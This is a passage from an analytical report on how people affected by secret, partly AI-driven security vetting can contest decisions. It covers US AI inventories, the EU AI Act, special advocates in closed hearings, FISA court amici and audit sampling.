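Aler Tubella and colleagues propose writing another document in advance, a "compliance contract" that turns the legal rules into conditions a computer can check. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated prices rose by as much as 30% after a rival airline went bankrupt. A suitable condition would be that cheaper seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. When someone contests a decision, the reviewer checks whether the system met the conditions in that case, without having to explain how the model works. A condition for a vetting system could bar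 refusals based on phone records more than six months old. As Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge, the approach works best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. It would therefore help much less with a rule that requires a suspicion to be reasonable.

### What US law gives a proxy

Federal law requires most US agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them where practicable. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, adds safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists the safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and an appeals process. Agencies had until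 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI.

The safeguards could produce several of the records a proxy needs, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept some systems out of the high-impact category by arguing that a human makes the decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, gives the example of border towers that detect people and alert agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts". Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. She also argues more broadly that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it, but she does not measure this influence. An agency could test her claim by having some officials decide the same cases without seeing the output.

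One of the systems DHS moved out of the category in 2026 is similar to the one in the engineer's case. Immigration officers use the Consular Consolidated Database, with facial recognition, to look for fraud when they screen visa applications. According to FedScoop, DHS said the system works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. An agency could describe the engineer's vetting system the same way.

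The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. These findings conflict less than they seem to. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that GAO checked whether the information was there, while the critics asked whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks. GAO also reported before the April deadline, which DHS missed by months, and before DHS posted a revised inventory in July that lacked some earlier entries on safeguards.

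The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE uses to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, shows that a completed field can be of little use. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered that it had established sufficient protocols, but it gave no results or error rate. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to another part of DHS, so a proxy seeking test results would need to ask there instead.

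Inventories can also omit systems. EconoTimes reports that the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that it had left off its public inventory without a formal justification. Lawsuit records described by Lawfare show that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. FedScoop reported that the FBI has 139 approved AI uses, more than double the number it lists publicly.

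National security agencies have wide exemptions. *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) explains that the law on AI inventories does not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to publish theirs, and that OMB's 2024 rules excluded AI in national security systems. The 2025 memo that replaced those rules also excludes it. The two groups were unsure which rules applied to systems with both security and civilian uses.

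Since September 2026, the chief AI officer at DHS has been able to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its ban on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In an interview for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule, and that the waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and does not have to be reported to Congress.

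### What the EU AI Act will give a proxy

If the engineer were applying to attend a conference in Lyon, a system that scored her security risk would be classed as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Such a system must log events automatically, and the agency using it must normally keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including a tool that only an intelligence service uses for such work.

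High-risk systems are also registered in an EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities, mainly data protection regulators, can access.

Article 77 of the *EU AI Act*, in its original wording, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain any documentation the Act requires, if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to arrange a test of the system. This is the closest the Act comes to giving them rerun access. But an equality body that cannot see the restricted register may not know which system to ask about. In 2025 the Commission proposed sending document requests through the market surveillance authority too, which would add a step.

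Any person or organisation can complain to that authority about a breach of the Act without needing standing. The authority must take the complaint into account but need not rule on it for the person affected. People can also demand an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, though national law can restrict this right.

Most of this will come later than planned, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the duties for high-risk systems. For law enforcement and border management, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Older systems may take longer. The Act as first adopted set a deadline of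 August 2030 for public authorities to bring systems already in use into compliance, and a deadline of the end of that year for AI in the EU's large border databases.

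## Special advocates in closed hearings

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents an excluded person's interests in a closed hearing. The advocate reads the secret file, has a duty to object and can ask the judge to make the government answer, but usually cannot ask the affected person what the file means. In the engineer's case, the advocate would see the messages but might never hear about the phone bill. British and Canadian cases give some idea of how much this restriction matters, though their secret evidence came mostly from informants, intercepted calls and intelligence officers, not from AI.

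Britain introduced special advocates for deportation cases in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) that the existing procedure was unfair. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended their use to ordinary civil claims, where courts had previously protected secret evidence by excluding it. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, explains in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) that ministers complained this forced them to settle claims they could have defended. The ministers called the choice "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". JUSTICE, a law reform charity, told Ouseley's review that the procedure was inherently unfair.

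### The British procedure step by step

Suppose the engineer had applied for a British visa and asked the High Court to review the refusal. The government would first ask for a declaration that it may use closed material, meaning evidence that the court and the government see but she does not. The minister must already have considered having the evidence excluded instead. The judge then decides whether the case would require a disclosure that would damage national security, and whether a closed procedure serves the "fair and effective administration of justice". The judge need not see all the closed material at this stage. The judge may refuse the declaration even if the case passes these tests, but Ouseley's report for the UK government found that no judge had ever done so.

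The Attorney General appoints the advocate. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, the High Court judge Chamberlain (2026) recalls that detainees in some early cases refused to deal with their advocates because the Attorney General also advised the ministers detaining them. Since about 2005, excluded people have nearly always chosen their own advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers. A support office set up in 2006 delivers the secret papers and handles correspondence. It is meant to act independently, but its staff work for the same legal department that defends the government in these cases.

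Before opening the file, the advocate can talk freely with the engineer, but neither knows what they need to discuss. The engineer might describe her work, her family and the conference without mentioning that she got a new phone number last spring.

Once the advocate has seen the closed material, they need the judge's permission to discuss the case, and the government can see the request and object. The engineer may still write to the advocate through her own lawyer, but the advocate can only acknowledge the letter. Special advocates have told Parliament and the government that they rarely ask for permission, partly because a request could reveal their thinking to the government.

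The advocate next argues that some of the closed material could safely be given to the engineer, in full or in summary. The judge cannot order a disclosure that would damage national security. But if the government refuses to disclose material that the judge thinks the engineer should have, the judge can stop the government from relying on it or make the government concede the point.

In some cases the excluded person is entitled to a summary, known as a gist. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court reasoned that a man accused of attending a training camp at a named place on named dates could give his advocate an alibi or another explanation for being there. Others were accused of raising money for terrorists. They had seen evidence of the money but not of its alleged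 link to terrorism, so they could not answer the accusation. Later that year, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same reasoning to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. It held that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the sources stay secret.

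A gist that mentioned messages from her phone number would probably be enough for the engineer to find the mistake. But British courts have not generally required gists in immigration cases, and in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011) the Supreme Court refused to require one for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance.

At the closed hearing, the advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and makes arguments about the evidence. The judge may then write two judgments, one of them closed to the engineer, so she could lose her case without ever reading the reason.

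### Eleven questions for MI5

The most obvious objection to this procedure is that an advocate who cannot ask for an explanation is likely to miss context errors, such as a misreading of messages about a leaking roof. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) tests a similar point, though the error there was a false fact rather than a missing explanation.

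In 2022 the Attorney General went to court to stop the BBC from naming a man whom the judgments call X. The BBC planned to report that X was a violent extremist who had abused two partners and was an agent of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. A senior MI5 officer stated that the service had neither confirmed nor denied to the journalist, Daniel De Simone, that X was an agent. But in June 2020 MI5's head of communications had, with permission, told De Simone that X was an agent. This mattered because the judge was deciding what to hide from the BBC, and there was less reason to hide something that MI5 had already told it.

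The special advocates representing the BBC's interests were suspicious and asked for notes of the calls. When the government replied that there were none, they sent eleven more questions, asking whether notes had ever existed, what searches MI5 had made, how the witness could be so certain, and whether the person who actually spoke to De Simone could make a statement. MI5 answered that nobody had made notes and that it had no policy requiring them for all such calls. Both answers now appear to be false. The officer who made the calls later said he had "almost certainly" taken notes, and MI5's media policy required staff to write up all such contacts.

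The government also argued that the BBC had not contradicted its account. De Simone had said that the account did not match his memory, but the advocates' questions and MI5's answers were all closed, so he did not know there was more to contradict. He had a recording of one of the calls. The advocates could have asked for permission to consult him, but MI5's answers arrived five days before the main hearing.

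The false account lasted until December 2024, when MI5's lawyers listened to the recording. By then MI5 had also used the account against "Beth", one of the women X had abused, in a case before another tribunal. That tribunal had let MI5 keep refusing to say whether X was an agent, and had praised how far MI5 had gone to protect the policy.

This case supports the objection and extends it to errors in records. It also shows that the advocates were of some use without their client's help. MI5 had treated the lack of a written record as proof that nothing had happened, and the advocates saw that this reasoning was weak, but that was not enough to disprove MI5's conclusion. The consequences for the BBC were limited, since it has not asked the court to lift the ban on identifying X. We cannot tell how often similar things happen, because few excluded people have recordings of their conversations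 with MI5, as the BBC did.

Advocates therefore depend heavily on the government's honesty, and the penalties for misleading them are uncertain. Two inquiries commissioned by MI5 found no deliberate deception, but the judges held that the inquiries were too flawed to rely on. Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that the government promised tighter oversight after a further inquiry found that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account". In November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). It left open a criminal prosecution. Green, in *Spies and judges*, doubts that one will follow. Green also objects to the court's view that it was badly placed to test the evidence, because testing evidence is part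 of a court's job.

### What advocates can win

Advocates can still achieve a good deal with documents alone. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence agencies sent the CIA questions to put to him under torture. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had worked on a similar claim by Abu Zubaydah, the prisoner in the US state secrets case. She knew from the closed files what the government had searched for and disclosed in that case, and argued that it should do the same for al-Libi. In December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in her favour on how widely the government had to search. Al-Libi could not have made this argument himself, because he had never seen Zubaydah's file.

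Five weeks later, government staff went to her office while she was out, opened her safe, took the Zubaydah files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the staff was on the legal team defending the government against al-Libi. Intelligence agency lawyers had discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

Chamberlain found no basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. He accepted that the agencies had a genuine security reason for wanting the files back, and declined to find that they had acted for an improper purpose. But he found no pressing need to take the files before her next hearing, and criticised the support office for not resisting. The government apologised for a "collective failure" and returned everything after a court hearing in February 2026. Nobody on the government's side seems to have read her notes. Even so, another advocate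 might hesitate to press as hard as she did.

### The number of cases and the advocates' complaints

Ouseley's review counted 54 applications for closed procedures under the 2013 Act in its first five years: 35 in England and Wales, 19 in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) gives 13 applications for the year to June 2025, so the rate has not changed much. Courts made 16 declarations that year, some on older applications, and revoked none. They also gave 5 closed and 6 open final judgments on the substance of cases. One of the listed cases, a challenge to the cancellation of a work visa, is fairly close to the engineer's situation.

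These numbers cover only people who knew enough to bring a case or whom the government took to court. They don't show how often an advocate exposed an error, so we cannot use them to calculate what share of errors advocates catch.

Ouseley's review covered how the procedure worked, not whether it should exist. He recommended that the government publish more detail about each case and report on whether the courts had enough security-cleared staff, and the latest annual report does both. The advocates wanted much more, having complained for years that the government disclosed documents late and that they had no practical way to call evidence or consult a cleared expert. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), the government did not publish its own submission to the review, though the advocates published a reply.

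In April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects, the Law Gazette reported. Staffing and training were among the disputed issues. The government published its response to Ouseley's review a month later, just before Parliament dissolved for an election. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), himself a special advocate, found the response full of open-ended intentions and said that his return depended on concrete changes.

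The complaint about delay still looks justified. In the al-Libi case Chamberlain was dissatisfied with the pace of disclosure in late 2025. In a Northern Irish claim over wrongful arrest, the police applied to withhold material in June 2017 and the court took four years to decide. The claimants lost in 2025, more than nine years after the police first asked for a closed procedure. The Society of Conservative Lawyers distinguishes the unfairness built into closed hearings from the extra unfairness caused by poor support for advocates. Better staffing and earlier disclosure could reduce the extra unfairness without changing the ban on contact.

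### Canada's security certificates

Canada lets ministers sign a certificate declaring a non-citizen a security threat, which can lead to detention and deportation. A Federal Court judge decides whether the certificate is reasonable. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court struck down the procedure because the accused could not see the secret evidence and nobody challenged it for them. Parliament added special advocates the following year.

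Canadian advocates also need a judge's permission to talk to the person after seeing the secret file. But in *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to be generous with permission and to refuse only if the government shows a real risk of a harmful disclosure. A Canadian advocate for the engineer could request permission to ask her when she got her phone number, and the government would have to show why that question risked such a disclosure. The rule helps less when any useful question would reveal the secret.

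Three certificate cases show what the advocates could do. In 2008, lawyers for Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, established that the intelligence service had wrongly destroyed original notes of its interviews. The special advocates then pressed for disclosure of more of the secret evidence. When the judge ordered it, the ministers withdrew the evidence and admitted that the rest could not support the certificate. The certificate collapsed in 2009, with the withdrawn evidence still untested.

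Hassan Almrei, a Syrian, had been in detention since 2001. In closed hearings his advocates challenged the informants against him, and the judge found that the government had failed in its duty to review the information it held before signing a new certificate in 2008. Almrei explained in open court why he had gone to fight in Afghanistan and Tajikistan in the 1990s, and outside experts disputed the government's account of the commander he had followed. The judge quashed the certificate in 2009. The advocates were good at exposing problems in the files, but much of the context came from Almrei and the experts.

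In the case of Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian, the government belatedly revealed that an informant had failed a lie detector test. The court should have been told sooner, even though lie detectors are unreliable, and the judge gave the special advocates access to the informant's file. They could not listen to some intercepted conversations because the intelligence service had destroyed the recordings and kept only summaries. The judge upheld the certificate in 2010, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2014.

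Two of the three certificates therefore failed after special advocates became involved. Three cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and the advocates were only one reason for the results. But in each case they questioned how the government had collected, kept or described its evidence, which they could do without asking the client.

### Israel's judges

Israel normally uses no special advocate in hearings on administrative detention, which means holding someone without trial because of what they might do. The judge reads the secret evidence and questions security officers without the detainee or defence lawyer present. The judge can ask hard questions, and no lawyer is put in the awkward position of representing someone they cannot talk to. But the judge has to both think of the objections and decide whether they are sound.

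*Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* (Krebs 2012) examined 322 administrative detention cases that Israel's Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2010. The court did not order a release or openly reject the secret evidence in any of them. Judges sometimes pushed the government towards a shorter detention or an agreement, so they had more influence than the formal rulings suggest. The lower courts may also have already removed some of the weakest cases. The result gives little reason to think that a judge alone is an adequate substitute for a special advocate, though it does not prove that advocates would have won more releases.

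### When the closed evidence is a model's output

If the closed evidence against the engineer is a score of 83, cross-examination becomes harder because the witness may not be able to explain the score. The advocate would need the audit log, the ability to rerun the system, and a security-cleared expert to help choose the tests. The tests should also be private, because government staff who ran them would see which facts the advocate suspects. Chamberlain thought it would be "grossly unfair" for the government to see an advocate's notes, and a list of test runs could reveal much the same information.

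Some weak inferences would be easier to catch. Suppose the system flags 90% of dangerous applicants and 2% of harmless ones, and that 50 of 100,000 applicants are dangerous. It will flag 45 dangerous people and about 2,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of the people it flags are dangerous. An official might tell the court that the system is 98% accurate on harmless applicants, which is true but could make a flag sound more damning than it is. An advocate could correct this without knowing anything about the engineer.

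The engineer would still lack an explanation, and a score could make this worse. If the gist stated only that a computer assessed her as high risk, she would have nothing to answer. A useful gist would disclose that the refusal depended on her phone number, but the government might object that this would alert the man it was watching.

The advocate could get around this by asking better questions before opening the file. A vetting system tends to use the same kinds of data for everyone, so the advocate could ask every client when they got their phone number, who had used it before, and who their landlord and employer were. This would reveal nothing about the secret file, because everyone would get the same questions. The engineer would mention her new number, and if the man was her landlord, the advocate could recognise his name later. This would not work for a fact that nobody thought to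 ask about, and the government would have to tell advocates roughly what data the system uses.

Advocates would also need to carry knowledge from one case to another. Chamberlain noted that some had used closed material from one case to spot a failure to disclose in another, but he said that they need consent or the court's permission to use it. A problem with a human informant may affect only a few people, but an advocate who discovers that a vetting system has out-of-date phone records could have found a fault that affects hundreds of files, including those of people who have never gone to court and have no advocate.

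## Independent lawyers advising the US surveillance court

An advocate who finds out-of-date phone records can normally raise them only in one client's case. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could in principle deal with such a fault for everyone, because it approves the rules for the whole Section 702 programme once a year. But it usually hears only from the government's lawyers. Since 2015 Congress has required the court to bring in an independent lawyer for some matters, known as an amicus (short for *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court"). The public parts of the court's recent rulings concern human analysts and search tools, not AI models, though rules that let a model search the same data would presumably go through the same process.

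For a traditional wiretap, the government names a target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that such orders had between 500 and 999 targets in 2025. Under Section 702, the judge does not approve individual targets. In both cases, the judge relies on the government's account of the facts. That account was badly wrong in the FBI's applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

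### How an amicus enters a case

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the court to appoint an amicus when it thinks a request presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law". According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the judge can still decline to appoint one by finding that it is not appropriate. The judge can also appoint an amicus in any other matter, or let an outside person or organisation file a brief.

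The 2015 duty depends on whether the legal question is new, not whether the technology is. If an agency replaces a name-matching program with an AI model that scores travellers, and runs it under the same approved procedures, the judge may see no new legal question, even though the model makes quite different mistakes.

Congress closed part of this gap in 2024. The court must now appoint an amicus whenever it reviews Section 702 certifications or procedures, including amendments, even if they raise nothing new. A certification is the government's yearly request to collect a category of intelligence. The judge can decline to appoint an amicus by finding that an appointment is not appropriate or would probably cause undue delay, but no judge made such a finding under either law in 2024.

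Amici have to work quickly because the court must rule within 60 days of the government's submission or the appointment, whichever comes first. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes one yearly review. The government filed on 17 January, and four days later the judge appointed two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo. They had three weeks to study three certifications and the procedures of four agencies before filing their brief on 11 February. The government replied on 20 February, and the judge ruled on 18 March, the last day allowed. It helped that the amici could reuse arguments from a related case to which the same judge had appointed them in December. British special advocates find it much harder to carry arguments from one case to another.

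FISA gives an amicus access to the government's application or certification, legal precedents and any other material the judge considers relevant. An amicus with a security clearance can read classified material, but only as far as national security allows. An amicus who loses has no right of appeal and cannot require the judge to refer a legal question to a higher court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review. If the judge does refer one, an amicus may argue it there.

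### An adviser with no client

A special advocate represents the excluded person's interests, whereas an amicus helps the court and is free to agree with the government. In the 2025 review, Jeffress and Mayo advised that the government's small changes to its procedures raised no statutory or constitutional concerns. They also thought the court's reasons for approving the previous year's procedures applied "with equal force" to the new ones. They may well have been right, but no one in the case represented a person who could ask how the procedures had affected her.

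One of the changes concerned the vetting of foreign travellers. Searches of Section 702 data must normally be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but the National Security Agency (NSA) may search for information about foreign travellers without meeting this standard. The first step of the vetting is automatic. If a search turns up information about an American, a senior official must approve sharing it with other agencies, and the change narrowed one of the permitted grounds for sharing to terrorism and drug trafficking. The NSA reported that it had never shared anything under this provision.

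So the amici examined the rules for the kind of search that led to the engineer losing her visa, but the change they were assessing would protect an American whose name appeared in her results and would not help with a phone number that had been reassigned. The court had also asked amici about travel vetting before its September 2024 ruling, according to ODNI (2025). But the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not cover foreigners outside the United States, so an amicus has little basis for a constitutional objection on her behalf.

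An amicus also rarely has reason to check one person's facts. The judge chooses the questions, which in 2025 were what a new legal definition meant and whether the procedures complied with the law. An amicus with the right technical help could catch a rule error, and perhaps a pattern error if the government supplied the test results. The engineer's wrong phone number would come up only if somebody had already reported it.

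### How often the court refuses

In 2024 the court received 352 applications of all types, apart from Section 702 certifications. It denied 15 in part and none in full. The two surveillance courts made seven amicus appointments that year, involving five people. The Administrative Office counts each person separately, and two of the appointments were for the same drug trafficking case, so amici took part in at most six matters. For nearly all the other applications, the judge and the court's staff had to think of the objections themselves.

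Figures for 2025 are available for surveillance and physical search applications, and the table compares them with 2024 figures for the same types. At the end of 2024, one application was still awaiting a decision.

| Proposed surveillance and search applications | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 308 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive changes to the order | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
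| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

The court modified or denied, at least in part, about 26% of the applications it decided in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The Justice Department's figures are far more favourable to the government. The department counted 254 final applications in 2025, 250 of them for electronic surveillance, and reported that the court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight.

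The two counts differ because the Administrative Office starts with the proposed application and the Justice Department starts with the final one. The government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it can change or withdraw the proposal once it learns of the court's concerns. Suppose the FBI asks to monitor four phones and the court indicates that the evidence supports only three. The FBI drops the fourth and files a final application for three, which the judge signs. The Justice Department counts one approval without changes, while the Administrative Office counts one partial denial.

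Even the Administrative Office's figures omit some of the court's influence. If the government satisfies a sceptical judge by adding facts to the application, that counts as a modification only if the order also changes. A modification may only shorten the surveillance or require an extra report, so 82 modifications do not mean that the court caught 82 errors. Neither count shows how many mistaken applications the court approved, or how often an amicus changed the result.

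### The surveillance technique the court refused

In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a surveillance technique that remains secret (ODNI 2025, News Release 14-25). Besides probable cause about the target, FISA requires probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each of the "facilities or places" under surveillance, such as a phone number or an email account. The judge appointed an amicus because the case raised novel or significant legal issues. The court denied the application because the FBI had not shown probable cause for each facility.

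ODNI does not describe the amicus's argument, so the refusal is not evidence that the amicus changed the outcome. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons* summarises an earlier case on the same requirement, in which the amici argued for a narrow reading of "facility". The later amicus may have argued something similar. One of the earlier amici was Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist, which suggests that the court could also appoint an expert to examine an AI system.

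The test would help the engineer, but Section 702 has no such test for each phone. A judge who applied it to her number would have to ask who was using the phone now, and might discover that the watched man's contact had given up the number.

### The drug-trafficking certification

In 2024 Congress added information about international drug trafficking to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. The government then asked to use Section 702 to collect information about illicit opioids, cocaine and another category of drug that it has kept secret. Its targets did not need any link to a foreign government or terrorist group. Jeffress and Mayo were the amici.

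Under the definition, information about a foreigner only has to *relate to* the United States' ability to protect itself against drug trafficking, while information about an American has to be *necessary* to it. Suppose the NSA is collecting the messages of a chemist in Mexico who supplies a cocaine laboratory. He writes to a cousin in Tucson, who complains that a neighbour is selling drugs. The complaint has something to do with drug trafficking, but the United States probably doesn't need it to protect itself against the international trade. An analyst who searches the collected messages for the cousin's name is supposed to apply the stricter standard.

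On 20 February 2025 the judge approved the government's plan for choosing targets but found that the NSA's and CIA's procedures for searching, keeping and sharing the data were unlawful. The procedures did not expressly mention the stricter standard or explain how to apply it. The government replied that the procedures adopted the standard by using FISA's definition, and that staff knew the rules about Americans well. The judge thought this was not enough for a programme that would collect so many irrelevant messages, including those of fairly minor figures in the drug trade. The judge was also concerned that agencies could pass evidence of ordinary drug crime to the police without an extra safeguard.

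ODNI (2025) calls these "narrow grounds". The government amended the procedures to address the problems, and the court approved them on 9 April, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. The FBI can give technical help but cannot use the collected data for its own investigations.

We cannot tell from the judge's and ODNI's accounts whether the amici raised the missing standard for Americans or helped the judge to see it. When the judge recalled the case a month later, the judge attributed only one argument to them, about the "plain and ordinary meaning" of the new drug definition. They seem to have lost that argument, because the judge held that information did not have to concern production, distribution or financing in the literal sense. The judge presented the missing standard as the court's own finding, and ODNI's account of the ruling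 does not mention the amici.

The amici's advice in the yearly review is also hard to interpret. Their brief accepted similar search rules for terrorism, weapons and foreign governments nine days before the judge rejected the drug rules. This was not necessarily inconsistent, since the judge later drew the same distinction, reasoning that narrower targets would bring in fewer irrelevant messages about Americans. Both sides had permission to file a further brief on what the drug ruling meant for the other rules, but neither did, though a lawyer with a client might have.

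Still, the court found an error in the rules before the collection began and got it corrected in under two months. No affected person could have objected at that stage, because there were none yet.

### The 2026 ruling and the lapse of Section 702

The court's next yearly ruling, on 17 March 2026, dealt with tools that filter search results. Agencies use them to find information about people who have communicated with surveillance targets. When the FBI searches for an American by name, it must normally write down the factual basis for the search, get approval from a lawyer or supervisor and keep a record. An analyst who picks out the same person with a filter might avoid all three steps. An FBI tool had already exposed this risk.

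The court told agencies to "re-engineer" the filters to follow the rules for searches about Americans, according to government talking points that the New York Times obtained (The American Prospect, 2026). As of May, the government had not declassified the opinion itself. Savage and Barnes (2026) noted that such rulings usually take months to appear, so the public was unlikely to learn about the past year's violations before Congress voted on renewing the law. The March 2025 opinion came out almost six months after the judge signed it.

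This delay also makes amici hard to assess. While an opinion stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an amicus found a problem, the government reported it, or the amicus argued that it was harmless.

Although Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, companies must still hand over data under the March ruling. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared those companies would bring a court challenge, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026) described in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* an effort by two senior Democrats to do so before newly elected members took their seats. Privacy groups want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans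 and oppose attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled that question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. If it restores the law, the next yearly review, when an amicus could next take part, would probably come in early 2027.

### Proposals for stronger amici

In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Patrick Leahy to strengthen the role of amici. It would have brought them into more cases, including those involving new surveillance technology or investigations of political and religious groups. It would also have given them wider access to documents and let them raise their own issues and ask for a higher court to review a ruling. The bill containing the amendment never became law, and the Senate rejected a similar amendment in 2024.

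The objection that amici would delay urgent surveillance seems weak for the yearly Section 702 review, since the court already finishes it within 60 days and judges never used the exception for undue delay in 2024. A right to seek an appeal need not stop collection either, if the existing rules stay in force in the meantime. The objection is stronger for individual wiretaps, because a process that can now take about seven days would become much slower if every amicus took three weeks, as Jeffress and Mayo did. FISA lets the Attorney General begin emergency surveillance before applying to the court, but most applications are not emergencies.

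To get around this, amici could check a random sample of wiretap applications after the surveillance has started, comparing each with the FBI's own file to look for facts the FBI left out. These checks would not delay surveillance, and they would give the court an error rate for the applications it approves.

The other main objection is secrecy. An amicus who reads an FBI file may learn an informant's name, and each extra reader adds some risk. But amici already have clearances and read classified procedures, and the government's view of what must stay secret can change quickly. The number of Section 702 certifications was at first blacked out in the Administrative Office's 2024 report, but by June 2025 the executive branch no longer considered it classified, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.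 The case for wider access to procedures and test results therefore seems fairly strong, though informants' identities deserve more caution.

An amicus with the power to raise new issues could ask the NSA how often it checks whether a phone number has been reissued. A rule requiring this check would help every applicant with a reissued number, including people who never learn why they were refused. But the judge might have no legal basis for imposing that rule. FISA's limits on searching and sharing mostly protect Americans, and Congress has told the Attorney General to make sure the search rules allow the vetting of all foreign travellers. Congress has not given those travellers a comparable right to accurate vetting, and an amicus cannot create one.

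## Inspectors general, auditors and oversight boards

Auditors can examine the files of people affected by a surveillance programme without waiting for a lawsuit or complaint. An amicus reads the programme's rules but rarely sees those files. In the US government, inspectors general do much of this auditing. They are officials who audit and investigate an agency from within, and they can demand documents and interview staff but can only recommend changes. Most of the audits described below examined human analysts and ordinary software, while one examined modern AI, in the form of chatbots in veterans' hospitals.

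### From choosing a file to following up

Suppose an inspector general audits the vetting system that left the engineer in Nairobi without a visa. The auditor picks some files, at random or because they look suspicious, and checks every factual claim in them against its source document. According to the engineer's file, a man under surveillance exchanged messages with her phone number, so the auditor looks up the messages and then the database entry that links the number to her.

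Next the auditor classifies any errors. A misspelled street name probably changed nothing, but a wrong phone number is material, meaning it could have changed the decision. The auditor recommends remedies, the agency replies in writing, and the inspector general later checks whether the agency did what it promised.

The engineer's file could pass this check. The messages are real and the database correctly lists her as the owner of the number, so every claim matches its source. The auditor would probably catch the mistake only by asking the phone company when she got the number.

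### The chance of finding a rare fault

Auditors can seldom read every file. If a fault affects a share p of all files, a file chosen at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and all the files in a random sample of n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty file is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of files with the fault | Chance that 100 files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
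|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | more than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

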